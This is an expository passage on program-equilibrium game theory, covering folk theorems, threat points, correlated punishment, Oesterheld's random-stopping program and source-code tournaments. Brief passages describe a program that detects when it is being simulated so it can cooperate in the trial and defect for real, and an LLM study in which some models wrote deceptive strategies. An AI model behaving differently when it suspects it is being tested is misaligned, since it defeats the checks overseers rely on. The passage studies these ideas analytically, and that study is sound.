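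His theorem covers every two-player base game with non-negative payoffs in which each player's highest possible payoff is above this threat point. For any joint distribution over moves that gives each player at least the threat point, and any error ε above zero, there is some δ below 1 at which the program game has an exact equilibrium where each player's expected payoff is within ε of what the distribution gives them.

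Fortnow first adjusts the target, if necessary, by adding a small probability of each player's favourite outcome, so that both players expect more than ε above their threat points. He then makes the random strings long enough that rounding the probabilities changes each player's expected payoff by at most ε/2, and chooses δ so close to 1 that running the programs reduces it by at most another ε/2. Both players still expect more than their threat points, so neither gains by submitting a different program. Changing only the random string doesn't help either, as in any jointly controlled lottery.

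Fortnow's theorem covers more payoffs than Tennenholtz's because it allows correlated play and its threat points can be lower. The lower threat points matter, for example, in matching pennies with 1 added to every payoff, so that the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 0. In one equilibrium, Row wins about 90% of the time and Column expects only about 0.2. If Column submits any other program, Row's program runs it and wins, so Column gets 0.

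If programs could toss private coins, Column would deviate to a program that shows heads or tails with equal probability, for an expected payoff of 1. Row's program could still run Column's, but the trial run would use a different coin toss and so wouldn't reveal Column's actual move. Banning private randomness removes this protection, which adds equilibria here, and Column does worse in many of them than in the base game's only equilibrium.

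Foreseeing the deviator's move can also create an equilibrium in games where no lottery over moves would. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the larger number wins 100. A punisher who names a number first cannot stop a deviator from winning almost every time. Fortnow's programs both name 1 if their texts match, so each player gets just under 50. If the texts differ, Fortnow's program runs the other program and names a number one larger than the other's, so a deviator gets 0 instead of nearly 100.

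### When time costs destroy an equilibrium

Fortnow requires a player's highest possible payoff to be above the threat point because running a program uses up part of the payoff. He gives a game in which Row has nothing to spare:

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row plays U | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Row can guarantee a payoff of 1 by playing U and can never get more. Suppose the target payoffs are 1 for Row and 3 for Column. The players could reach them by playing (U, L) half the time and (D, R) the other half. Alternatively, Column could always play R while Row plays U with probability ⅔, which gives Column 4 × ⅔ + 1 × ⅓ = 3. Without time costs, Tennenholtz's program makes the second plan an equilibrium.

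No equilibrium of Fortnow's game has payoffs close to 1 and 3. Row would rather play U immediately than spend time reading Column's text, so in any equilibrium Row's program must move at once, without responding to Column's program. It cannot always play D, because Column would then get at most 1. But if Row plays U with any positive probability, Column prefers L to R, since L gives Column 5 instead of 4 against U and the same payoff against D. Once Column plays L, Row gets 0 from D and therefore always plays U, which gives Column almost 5.

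Time costs can also reduce what a player is able to secure. Fortnow considers chess with 100 points for a win, 50 for a draw and 1 for a loss. Even if perfect play guaranteed a draw, a program that searched the whole game tree would use so much time that its owner would do better by resigning immediately. (This assumes that there is no fast way to play perfectly.)

### Two punishers against one deviator

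With more than two players, punishers may also need to coordinate their hidden moves. Suppose player 1 chooses A or B, while players 2 and 3 each choose H or T. Player 1's payoffs are as follows.

| | Players 2 and 3 both play H | They play different moves | Both play T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 plays A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 plays B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the earlier game, where a player guesses the face that two punishers will show, Player 1 has four possible threat points, depending on what the punishers and the deviator can foresee or hide.

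**The punishers foresee player 1's move.** They both play H against A and both play T against B. Player 1 gets 0.

**The punishers share a secret draw.** They both play H with probability *h* and both play T with probability *t*. Player 1's expected payoff is 1 − *h* from A and 1 − *t* from B. Since *h* + *t* is at most 1, the punishers cannot push both payoffs below ½. They can make each exactly ½ by tossing one fair coin and both playing the side it shows.

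**The punishers draw independently.** Suppose player 2 plays H with probability *x* and player 3 plays H with probability *y*. Player 1 expects 1 − *xy* from A and 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) from B. To push both below ¾, the punishers would need *xy* and (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) both to be above ¼. The product of these two numbers, *x*(1 − *x*) × *y*(1 − *y*), would then be above 1/16, which is impossible because *x*(1 − *x*) and *y*(1 − *y*) are each at most ¼. Player 1 can therefore always expect at least ¾, and expects exactly ¾ if each punisher flips a separate fair coin.

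**Player 1 foresees the punishers' moves.** Player 1 plays B if both punishers play H and A if both play T. If one plays H and the other T, either A or B works, so player 1 always gets 1. Foreseeing one punisher's move is enough. For example, if player 2 is going to play H, player 1 gets 1 by playing B, whatever player 3 does.

In every game the four threat points come in this order, although some may be equal. Punishers who can share a secret draw can also draw independently, and those who can draw independently can also make fixed moves. A single punisher has nobody to correlate with, so the ½ and the ¾ correspond to one number, the value in mixed strategies.

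Suppose the three players agree on a plan that gives player 1 an expected 0.6, and players 2 and 3 have no reason to deviate. The plan is an equilibrium if the punishers can share a secret draw, but not if they must draw independently. If the plan instead gives player 1 an expected 0.8, it is an equilibrium even when the punishers draw independently, but not when player 1's program can foresee their moves. Tennenholtz's programs draw independently and cannot foresee each other's draws, so his theorem uses ¾ as player 1's threat point.

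Partial correlation also helps the punishers. Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of Correlation*, measure correlation by mutual information, which is how much one player's move reveals about the other's. Separate coins give 0 bits, and a shared coin gives 1 bit. If players 2 and 3 share a coin half the time and use separate coins otherwise, they match with probability ¾, which is about 0.19 bits. Player 1 then expects 1 − ⅜ = ⅝, halfway between the ¾ expected against separate coins and the ½ expected against a shared coin, so the punishers get half the benefit of a shared coin with less than a fifth of a bit.

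### What player 1 can secure without knowing the punishers' probabilities

Player 1 must know the independent punishers' probabilities to guarantee ¾. If player 1 has to choose its own probabilities first and the punishers can respond to them, it does best by playing A and B with equal probability. This guarantees only ½, because players 2 and 3 can both play H for certain.

*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests when the world* (2026) proves that a guarantee of this kind is the same whether opponents randomize independently or in a correlated way. Either kind of mixture averages over fixed combinations of moves, so some fixed combination is at least as bad for player 1 as the mixture, and both kinds of opponents can play it.

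If player 1 faced a single opponent, the minimax theorem would make the guarantee equal to the threat point. Punishers who share a secret draw can act as a single opponent, and both values are then ½. Independent punishers cannot choose every joint distribution, so the threat point rises to ¾ while the guarantee stays at ½. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) therefore defines separate values for the two kinds of coalition and applies the minimax theorem only to coalitions that coordinate their draws.

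Punishers could close the gap without a shared secret if their programs could read the probability that player 1's program will play A. Both would play H if that probability was at least ½ and T otherwise, so player 1 could expect no more than ½. Tennenholtz's programs cannot do this because they only compare texts. Programs written in a richer language might be able to, but player 1's program could also try to work out the punishers' probabilities, and each side's calculation might then depend on the other's.

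### Why random numbers in the source code do not help

Players 2 and 3 could try to create a shared draw by each writing a random bit into their own program before submitting it. Both programs would play H if the bits matched and T if they differed. This is as random as a fair coin toss, but player 1's program can read both bits, so it plays B if they match and A if they differ, and gets 1 every time. The punishers would do better with separate private coins, which hold player 1 to ¾. A third bit from player 1 would not help, because player 1's program can read that bit too.

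The same kind of lottery works for choosing a target, even if every program can read the random bits. A program that used the result to make a different move would need a different text, and the other programs would punish it. But once they are punishing it, they have no further threat to stop it from using what it reads, so a punishment that requires randomness needs bits hidden from the deviator.

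A shared random sequence from outside has the same limitation. In the correlated program game of Cooper and colleagues, the deviator's program also receives the shared sequence, and the private sequences are independent. The punishers therefore have no random bits that they both know and the deviator doesn't. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this setting that allows correlated targets but uses threat points based on independent punishments. In the three-player game, their theorem covers plans that give player 1 more than ¾, but not one that gives 0.6.

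### Can the punishers share a secret?

In their 2007 draft, Kalai and colleagues leave open how their two-player theorem should extend to more players. They ask whether the other players could secretly correlate their punishment of a deviator, as some models of repeated games allow. They also ask whether every device should be visible to all the others, or whether a group could have devices visible only to its own members' devices. The answers affect which payoffs are equilibria.

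If players 2 and 3 could write bits that only their two programs could read, they could hold player 1 to ½. The published version suggests a joint lottery for punishers. This works with specially chosen devices that cannot react to the punishers' numbers, but not with programs that can read everything.

Researchers have studied secret correlation mostly in repeated games, where players can use earlier rounds to create a secret. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) constructs a punishment for players who have limited computing power but can remember some of their earlier coin tosses. The players first follow an agreed sequence of moves. If one deviates, the others use their next moves to exchange a secret random number by public-key encryption, then use that number to generate a long sequence of coordinated moves that look random to the deviator.

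In the three-player game, player 2 could spell out a public encryption key as a sequence of H's and T's. Player 3 could use it to encrypt a random number and spell out the result the same way. Player 1 would see every move but could not work out the number in a feasible amount of time, because only player 2 has the private key that decrypts it. Using the shared number, players 2 and 3 could then always match and hold player 1 to about ½ per round. The rounds spent on the exchange would matter little if the players were patient enough.

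Olivier Gossner had already used cryptography for this purpose in 1998, in repeated games where the players could communicate publicly. In 2000, he showed that the players didn't need to communicate. As Halpern and colleagues explain, his results cover games with three players who weight all rounds equally. Their construction works with any fixed number of players and allows the players to discount later rounds, but it gives an approximate equilibrium, in which a player could still gain a small amount by deviating.

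They also show that correlation makes equilibria easier to compute. In 2010, Christian Borgs and colleagues argued that finding even an approximate equilibrium is generally intractable in repeated games with three or more players. But a correlated punishment can be found by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. With independent punishers, the calculation involves products of probabilities, such as *xy* in the three-player game, which are not linear.

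In a repeated game, players may prefer not to carry out a threat to punish, because punishing may hurt them too. Halpern and colleagues address this in a second construction by limiting how long the punishment lasts. By contrast, a submitted program carries out its instructions even if its owner would now prefer otherwise.

But cryptography is harder to use when players can choose any program. For every public key, some program contains the matching private key. Halpern and colleagues note that a player would often gain by switching to that program after seeing the public key, even if no one could find the program efficiently. Their second construction therefore replaces keys frequently, so knowing one key helps a player little. In a program game, a private key written in the source code would offer no protection, because the deviator's program could read it.

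In other work on repeated games, players hide their correlation without encryption. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) studies a team playing against one opponent who sees only signals about the team's moves. It extends a 2007 result by Gossner and Tristan Tomala on how much such a team can secure by secretly correlating its moves. Gossner and Tomala assumed that the team also saw the opponent's signals, but the 2017 paper shows that the team can secure the same amount without seeing them.

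The opponent may also see every move but be unable to recognise the pattern. In *Online concealed correlation and bounded rationality*, players who can follow complex strategies help players limited to simpler ones to correlate their moves. An opponent of intermediate ability cannot detect the correlation, which lowers the payoff it can secure. Bavly and Peretz point out that limits on complexity can exclude some equilibrium outcomes as well as create new ones.

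In the ordinary program game, programs have no earlier rounds in which to create a secret. To create one, they would need to exchange messages while running. Each could then use private random bits to generate a key that did not appear in its text. The commitments of Peters and Troncoso Valverde, which respond to encrypted messages, come close to this.

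## How does random stopping let two programs run each other?

Fortnow's program runs its opponent only if the texts differ, so two matching copies never run each other. A simpler program would skip the comparison and copy whatever the opponent does:

> Run the other program on my text, and make the same move.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the copying program works well if Row submits it first and Column then replies. Column gets 3 by submitting a program that cooperates with Row's program and 1 by submitting one that defects. But if both players submit the copying program, the two programs run each other forever, as Howard warned, and neither makes a move.

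A fixed limit on the depth of these runs ends the regress but allows cheating. *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, a contest announcement on the web forum LessWrong, includes a sample entry that cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with one particular program that always cooperates. An opponent can beat this entry by cooperating with that program and defecting against every other text. The opponent then gets 4, because it reads a different text in the trial run than in the real game.

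### A small chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that uses its own text in the trial run and still finishes. Here ε is a small positive number:

> With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program on my text, and make the same move.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1, and each run draws a random number between 0 and 1 and stops if the number is below 0.1. Row's program draws 0.63, so it runs Column's program. That run draws 0.48, so it runs Row's program again. The new run draws 0.07 and cooperates. The simulated Column program copies this move, and Row's original program copies it too, so Row cooperates after a chain of three runs. Column's original program makes its own draws, so its chain may have a different length.

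Each run stops the chain with probability ε, so the chain continues beyond *n* runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1, the probability of continuing beyond 50 runs is about 0.5%. This probability approaches zero as *n* grows, so the program halts with probability 1, although there is no upper limit on the number of runs it may need.

Let *L* be the expected number of runs, including the first. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain with the same expected length. So *L* = 1 + (1 − ε)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the average chain has ten runs, nine of them simulated.

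Every chain ends with a run that cooperates, and all the earlier runs copy that move, so two copies of the program cooperate with certainty. The random numbers only end the computation and leave both moves predictable, whereas in matching pennies a program has to randomise to hide its move.

### When does deviating pay?

Suppose Row submits Oesterheld's program and Column submits one that cooperates with probability *p* when it reads Row's text. The trial run gives Column's program that same text and new random numbers, so it cooperates with probability *p* there too. Row's program therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and Column expects

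1 − *p* + 3(ε + (1 − ε)*p*) = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

If ε is below ⅔, Column's expected payoff increases with *p*, so Column does best to cooperate for certain and get 3. At exactly ⅔, Column gets 3 whatever *p* is. Above ⅔, Column does better to defect.

| ε | Average runs between two copies | Column's payoff from always defecting | Row's payoff against a constant defector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
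| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 3.4 | 0.2 |

The players don't need to use the same ε. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the condition that neither value exceeds ⅔ and at least one is above zero. If Row uses 0.1 and Column uses zero, only Row's program can end a chain. A chain then averages 19 runs if it starts with Row's program and 20 if it starts with Column's.

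A smaller ε protects Row better against a defector but makes the program slower against a copy of itself. With ε = 0.01, one chain in a hundred is longer than about 459 runs. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post, lists long run times among the program's weaknesses. In an interview with Oesterheld (Filan 2026, *49*), Daniel Filan similarly calls it wasteful for two programs to go back and forth so many times. Oesterheld suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain directly. For two copies of this program, it could work out that they always cooperate and skip the runs.

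### The link with repeated games

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. In a chain of runs, the innermost run is like the first round because it has no earlier move to respond to. The run that started it responds to its move, as in the second round, and so on out to the outermost run, which makes the real move.

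Running programs with random stopping resembles playing a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, in which only the last round's payoffs count. As Cooper and colleagues explain, players in such a game don't know whether they are in the last round, and a program likewise has no information about whether it is making the real move or another program is simulating it.

Suppose tit for tat plays against a constant defector with ε = 0.1. With probability 0.1, the first round is also the last, and the defector gets 4 while tit for tat gets 0. Otherwise each gets 1. The defector's expected payoff is therefore 1.3 and tit for tat's is 0.9, the same as in the program game. Oesterheld proved that programs built this way inherit properties of the repeated-game strategy, including how much an opponent can outscore them, which is 0.4 in this example.

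His general construction turns other strategies for two-player repeated games into programs. The player chooses an opening move and a rule for replying to each possible move by the opponent. With probability ε, the program makes the opening move. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and applies the rule to the resulting move. Either the opening move or the reply can be a mixed strategy. The rule can depend only on the opponent's last move, because the simulation returns only that move.

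The program game is not exactly equivalent to an ordinary repeated game, because the two players' chains of simulations end independently. In the battle of the sexes, suppose each player opens with their own favourite and then copies the other. In the repeated game, they swap choices every round and never match. In the program game with ε = 0.1, each program makes its owner's favourite choice with probability 10/19, independently of the other, so they match about half the time. When payoffs are additively separable, as in the standard prisoner's dilemma, this difference does not affect expected payoffs.

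### What can a program enforce if it sees one move?

Reply rules can support unequal splits in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both programs use ε = ⅓ and cooperate with these probabilities:

| | Opening move | After cooperation | After defection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row's program | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Column's program | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

Row's program then cooperates half the time overall and Column's three quarters of the time, so Row expects 2.75 and Column 1.75. If Row cooperates more or less often, Column's program raises or lowers its own rate by a third as much. Each unit of cooperation lowers Row's payoff by 1 directly and raises it by 3 × ⅓ = 1 through Column's response, so Row gains nothing by deviating. The same is true for Column. With other numbers, such programs can reach any pair of payoffs in which each player gets between 1 and 3.

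These programs can't reach the payoffs of 3.5 and 1.5 that Tennenholtz's program supports, in which Row cooperates half the time and Column always cooperates. Column's simulation of Row would produce a defection half the time. If Column's program always cooperated regardless, Row would do better by always defecting. If it sometimes punished a defection, it would no longer always cooperate. Tennenholtz's program can check that the other program's text contains the agreed probability of ½, but a single simulated move doesn't show whether a defection was part of the agreement.

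Neither player can get more than 3 if both use programs of this kind. Row's expected payoff changes linearly with how often Row cooperates. If Row sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects in equilibrium, this payoff must be the same however often Row cooperates, so it equals the payoff from always cooperating, which is never more than 3. If Row never cooperates, Column gets at most 1 and will not cooperate either, so Row gets 1.

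In some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, random stopping can't sustain even mutual cooperation. Suppose again that a lone defector gets 7 instead of 4. If ε is close to zero, Oesterheld's program cooperates about as often as its opponent does. An opponent that cooperates with probability 5/6 then gets about 3.08, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. No other reply rule helps, because Oesterheld's program already responds to each simulated defection by defecting, the harshest move it has. Tit for tat has the same weakness in the repeated game, where an opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating averages 3.5.

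A patient player can prevent this in the repeated game with a strategy called grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, but this strategy depends on the whole history of play. Another strategy, win-stay lose-switch, repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it otherwise, so it depends on both players' last moves. Oesterheld's program can't get this information by starting two simulations instead of one, because with ε = 0.1 each run would start 1.8 new runs on average, and the computation might never finish. The same problem arises in games with three or more players.

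### Programs that behave alike

Oesterheld's program treats any two opponents alike if they behave in the same way towards it, even if their code is written differently. This is its main advantage over programs that compare texts. Oesterheld's program can also run an opponent whose code is too complicated to analyse, such as a large neural network.

Small differences in behaviour also have only small effects. If the opponent cooperates 95% of the time, Oesterheld's program with ε = 0.1 cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955, while a text-comparing program would defect every time. The 2022 note also shows that Oesterheld's program cooperates fully with several programs that work by proving facts about their opponents, as long as ε is not too large.

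The random-stopping program doesn't cooperate with a text-comparing program. It gets 0.9 on average against one, the same as against a program that always defects. Game theory also has no agreed definition of the robustness Oesterheld is aiming for. He told Filan in an interview that a game theorist who saw his later work with Cooper found it strange that the paper didn't define robustness formally.

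The small chance of cooperating with a defector can lead other programs to defect. In the 2022 note, Oesterheld considers a cautious program that cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against a constant defector with at least some required probability. If the required probability is 0.95, the cautious program defects against Oesterheld's program with ε = 0.1, which defects against a constant defector only 90% of the time.

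### Should a program cooperate with one that always cooperates?

Oesterheld's program always cooperates with an unconditional cooperator and gets 3, although it could get 4 by defecting. Filan finds this disappointing, since in practice some people do submit simple programs that one could exploit. Oesterheld replies that an unconditional cooperator may be part of a more complicated strategy, in which the player randomises over a list of programs:

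- C₀ always cooperates.
- C₁ cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with C₀.
- C₂ cooperates if its opponent would cooperate with C₁, and so on.

None of these programs uses random numbers. C₁ works the same way as the sample entry from the LessWrong contest, which was easy to beat on its own. But suppose Row picks a program at random from the endless list, choosing Cₖ with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ. If Column's program defects against Cₖ, it gains 1 whenever Row submits Cₖ. It also loses 3 whenever Row submits Cₖ₊₁, which runs Column's program against Cₖ and copies the defection. Since Cₖ₊₁ is 1 − ε times as likely as Cₖ, defecting brings no average gain if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, which again means that ε must be no more than ⅔.

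If both players use this lottery, their programs always cooperate. Each simulation swaps one program for the one before it on the list, until the chain reaches C₀. The lottery can replace private randomness here because the players don't need to hide their moves. The list must be infinite, because if it ended, no program would check how the opponent treats the last one.

Whether to exploit an apparent cooperator therefore depends on who probably wrote it. Oesterheld thinks a program in a tournament should mostly exploit apparent cooperators, and guesses that perhaps 30% of entries do nothing useful.

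### Stalling and detecting a simulation

If Column's program never halts, Row's program will also run forever unless it happens to stop before simulating Column's. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined in that case and later restrict the programs that players may use. If failing to halt instead counts as defection, which the 2022 note allows, Column gets 1 + 3ε, the same as from always defecting.

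Column could do better with a program that recognises when it is being simulated. It would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game and get 4. Oesterheld's equilibrium rules this out because Column's program receives the same text both times and has no other way to tell the two apart. On a real computer, it might be able to tell from the clock or the list of running programs.

### Tournaments

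The LessWrong contest took place in 2013 and attracted 21 entries, according to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. Each program played every other program once. The top three ignored their opponents' source code and moved at random. One reader then ran the tournament another 100 times and found a different order:

| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average in the reruns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
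| Quinn | Usually waited nine seconds, then defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Defected against every opponent in the contest | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected with probability 0.8 | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected with probability 0.5 | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Defected with probability 0.5 | 38 | 32.03 |

In the reruns, the original winner fell to third place and the two fifty-fifty programs fell to sixth and seventh. Luck strongly affected the original scores. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 in the contest, but all averaged about 26.1 in the reruns.

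The second-best program in the reruns was designed to copy its opponent after checking that the opponent could reproduce its own text. Its author had expected it to meet many more copying programs it could cooperate with, but it never cooperated in the contest. This is weak evidence against copying as an equilibrium strategy, since an equilibrium only requires a program to be a best reply to the other equilibrium program. But it shows that copying may achieve little against opponents that are mostly random, careless or hostile.

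The best program in the reruns targeted programs that simulate their opponents. It cooperated with unconditional cooperators and waited nine seconds before defecting against everyone else. Programs had about ten seconds to move, so an opponent that ran it twice would time out and get 0 instead of the 1 from mutual defection. Oesterheld's program would run it only once and should just finish in time. The nine-second program also included a timing test to detect opponents that had removed the delay to simulate it faster.

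Filan took part in a later contest on Manifold, a prediction market site, where entrants wrote short JavaScript programs and the organisers disqualified any that ran for too long. This rule favours a larger ε. If the time limit allowed 50 runs, a chain between two copies would exceed it about 60% of the time with ε = 0.01, but only about 0.5% of the time with ε = 0.1.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had large language models write programs for such games and adapt them over repeated play. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative and others were deceptive. A deceptive program would defeat random stopping if it could tell a trial run from the real game, but otherwise it risks punishment whenever it defects.

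## Do programs that run each other need shared random bits?

Oesterheld's program runs one opponent and sees one move. It could support more agreements if it ran several opponents or looked further back, but the extra runs could keep it from ever finishing. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by having each program fix the depth of its simulations before it runs anything. If the programs share a random sequence, they can then reach all the payoffs from correlated play that give every player more than the threat point. If each program has only its own random numbers, some agreements are impossible for any program that learns about its opponents only by running them.

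### Why running two opponents fails

Suppose that each program in a three-player game stops with probability ε and otherwise runs both opponents. Let *h* be the probability that the whole computation finishes. Either the program stops at once or both runs have to finish, so

*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and the smaller one is correct when ε is below ½. With ε = 0.1, the computation finishes with probability 1/9 and otherwise runs forever. Any program that starts more than one run on average has some chance of running forever. Even an average of exactly one run makes the expected running time infinite.

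In some three-player games, programs can sustain cooperation by each running only one other program. Suppose each cooperator gives every player 1 unit, while each defector keeps 2 units instead. A program can cooperate with probability ε and otherwise pick one of the other two programs at random, run it and copy its move. If one player deviates and defects with probability *q*, each of the others defects with probability *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because they may copy the deviator or each other. The deviator gains 1 unit when it defects and loses 1 unit for each other player that defects, so deviating doesn't raise its expected payoff if ε is at most ⅓.

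This works because any defection leads to punishment for everybody. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, the punishment has to fall on the player who defected. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 units, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the other two nothing. Player 1 acts as a referee and can either do nothing or move 3 units from player 2 to player 3 or the reverse. If both cooperate and the referee does nothing, everyone gets 6.

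A defector gains 5. It loses 3 if the referee fines it and another 3 if the other player defects in return, so both punishments are needed to outweigh the gain. But if the referee's program runs only player 2's program and the result is a defection, that result doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3. If player 2 was punishing player 3, fining player 2 would reward player 3 for defecting first. Choosing at random which player's program to run doesn't solve this, whatever rule the referee uses for fines.

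### Choosing a step in advance

The repaired program relies on an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, which all the programs receive:

> Count the numbers before the first one below ε. This count is my step. At step 0, make my opening move. At any later step, run every program, including my own, at all earlier steps, and respond to the moves they make.

To run the programs at an earlier step, each program removes numbers from the front of the list. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.63, 0.48, 0.07. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so every program is at step 2. Each program runs all of them on the list that starts with 0.07, where they are at step 0 and make their opening moves. It also runs them on the list that starts with 0.48, where they are at step 1 and run the step 0 programs themselves to get the opening moves. It then has two complete rounds of moves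 to respond to.

A simulated program can't detect that any numbers are missing, because the rest of the list looks like any other random list. Every run is at a lower step than the program that started it, so no chain of runs can be longer than the first program's step. The programs therefore finish with probability 1 for any number of players, even if they use different values of ε. They also finish against many other kinds of programs, such as one that runs its opponents finitely often, never runs itself, and removes at most a fixed number of entries from the list.

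Each program repeats work that the programs it runs have already done. With three programs at step 10, each starts a tree of 4¹⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 runs. Large steps are rare, but the number of runs grows so fast that the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have an ε below ½. Only 30 of these runs are different, three for each earlier step. If the programs store each result and reuse it, the expected running time is finite. It grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε, provided that the rule for responding to past moves is quick to compute.

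### What programs can reach with shared numbers

Like Oesterheld's program, these programs behave as if they were playing a repeated game that ends at random. But they are all at the same step and see the whole history instead of one move, so they can use strategies such as grim trigger.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

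- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets 0. (A lone defector gets 14.)
- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, the lawyer costs that pirate 1 piece. If somebody defects, a single lawyer has no effect.
- If at least two pirates hire lawyers, each pirate gets 9, whatever the third does.

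With a shared list, the pirates can submit programs that cooperate as long as every earlier move was cooperative and otherwise hire a lawyer. Suppose one pirate's program first deviates at some step. If that step is the real one, the others are still cooperating and the pirate gains at most 4. If the real move comes later, the other two have seen the deviation and hired lawyers, so the pirate loses at least 1. The real move is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely to come later as at that step. When ε = 0.2, this ratio is 4, which is enough for the expected loss to cancel the expected gain. So if ε is 0.2 or less, no pirate can gain on average by deviating.

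The same calculation applies to the prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 7 and Oesterheld's program could not sustain mutual cooperation. Defecting gains 4 at the real step and loses 2 if the real step comes later, so grim trigger works if ε is at most ⅓.

Programs can correlate their play by following a schedule. In the entry game, Row could enter at even steps and Column at odd ones. The shared list puts both programs at the same step, so exactly one firm enters. With ε = 0.1, an even step has probability 10/19, and the firms expect about 5.26 and 4.74. A less regular schedule can give each exactly 5. If a target is feasible with correlated play and gives every player more than the threat point, then for small enough ε some schedule achieves it exactly. The schedule can also keep each player's expected payoff close to the target from every step onwards, so that nobody gains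 by abandoning it partway through. Cooper and colleagues take this from a 1991 result of Eric Maskin and Drew Fudenberg on repeated games, and use it to prove a folk theorem for any number of players.

The theorem doesn't apply to matching pennies, because no payoffs there give both players more than their threat points. It also requires the players to agree on ε and on the schedule, though their programs don't need identical code.

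### Why the programs penalise private draws

Each program also has private random numbers, which could make the scheme fail. If a pirate's program used a private number to decide whether to defect, the other programs could not learn its decision by running it with different numbers. They could give all the simulated programs the same private numbers, but this would correlate the simulated moves in a way that the real, independent numbers do not.

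Cooper and colleagues instead use a kind of run that returns the simulated program's move only if that program never read its private numbers. Otherwise it returns a mark, which the other programs can punish just as they punish a defection. The run returns a mark even if the program reads a private number and then ignores it.

Punishers can still use private random bits when they need to be unpredictable. Their moves then show up as marks, but this is harmless because the history already shows who deviated first.

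### One run shows a move and not a probability

Now suppose that each program has its own random list instead of a shared one. The programs can use the same procedure and still finish with probability 1, but they are usually at different steps. When pirate 2's program runs pirate 1's program, it uses a shortened version of pirate 2's list. The simulation shows what pirate 1's program does with those numbers, but pirate 1's real move depends on pirate 1's own list.

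This lets pirate 1 cheat by submitting a program that finds the first number below ε, looks at the next number, and defects if that number is below *q*. No simulation removes this number, because a program at step *T* removes at most *T* entries. In pirate 2's simulations, pirate 1 therefore defects either at every step or at none. Looking further back gives pirate 2 no more information, and the probability of seeing a defection is at most *q*. The same is true for pirate 3, whose list is different again. So there are three independent events, each with probability *q* or slightly less: pirate 1 really defects, pirate 2 sees a defection, and pirate 3 sees one.

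Let *q* = ¾ and ignore the small chance that a pirate is at step 0 and sees nothing. If pirates 2 and 3 respond to a defection by hiring lawyers, both do so with probability 9/16, and pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 when really defecting and 10 when not, which averages 13. The total is

9 × 9/16 + 13 × 7/16 = 10¾.

If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever pirate 1 defects. When pirate 1 cooperates, the payoff is 10 if neither of the others has seen a defection and 0 otherwise. This gives

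14 × ¾ + 10 × (¼)³ = 10 21/32.

Mixing the two responses cannot reduce what pirate 1 earns below the lower figure. Deviating therefore earns pirate 1 at least 10 21/32 instead of 10, so these programs can't sustain cooperation. Hiring lawyers worked when the list was shared because both pirates saw the same deviation and hired together. With separate lists, one often hires while the other does nothing.

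### Which agreements survive without shared numbers

Consider any agreement in which each player *j* is supposed to use a mixed strategy *s*ⱼ. Suppose player *i* deviates to another strategy *s*′ with probability *q*, in the same way as pirate 1. Each other player has a rule for responding to an unexpected move, and *r*ⱼ stands for *j*'s average response when *i*'s moves come from *s*′. If ε is tiny, the players in effect choose independently from

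(1 − *q*)*s*ᵢ + *qs*′ for player *i*, and (1 − *q*)*s*ⱼ + *qr*ⱼ for every other player *j*.

Cooper and colleagues show that programs of this kind can sustain the agreement only if, for each player, the others have response rules that make all such deviations unprofitable. The condition is also nearly sufficient. If every deviation costs the player at least *q* times some fixed positive amount, the agreement is an equilibrium for small enough ε. (Their printed condition gives this margin the opposite sign, but the proof needs it as stated here.)

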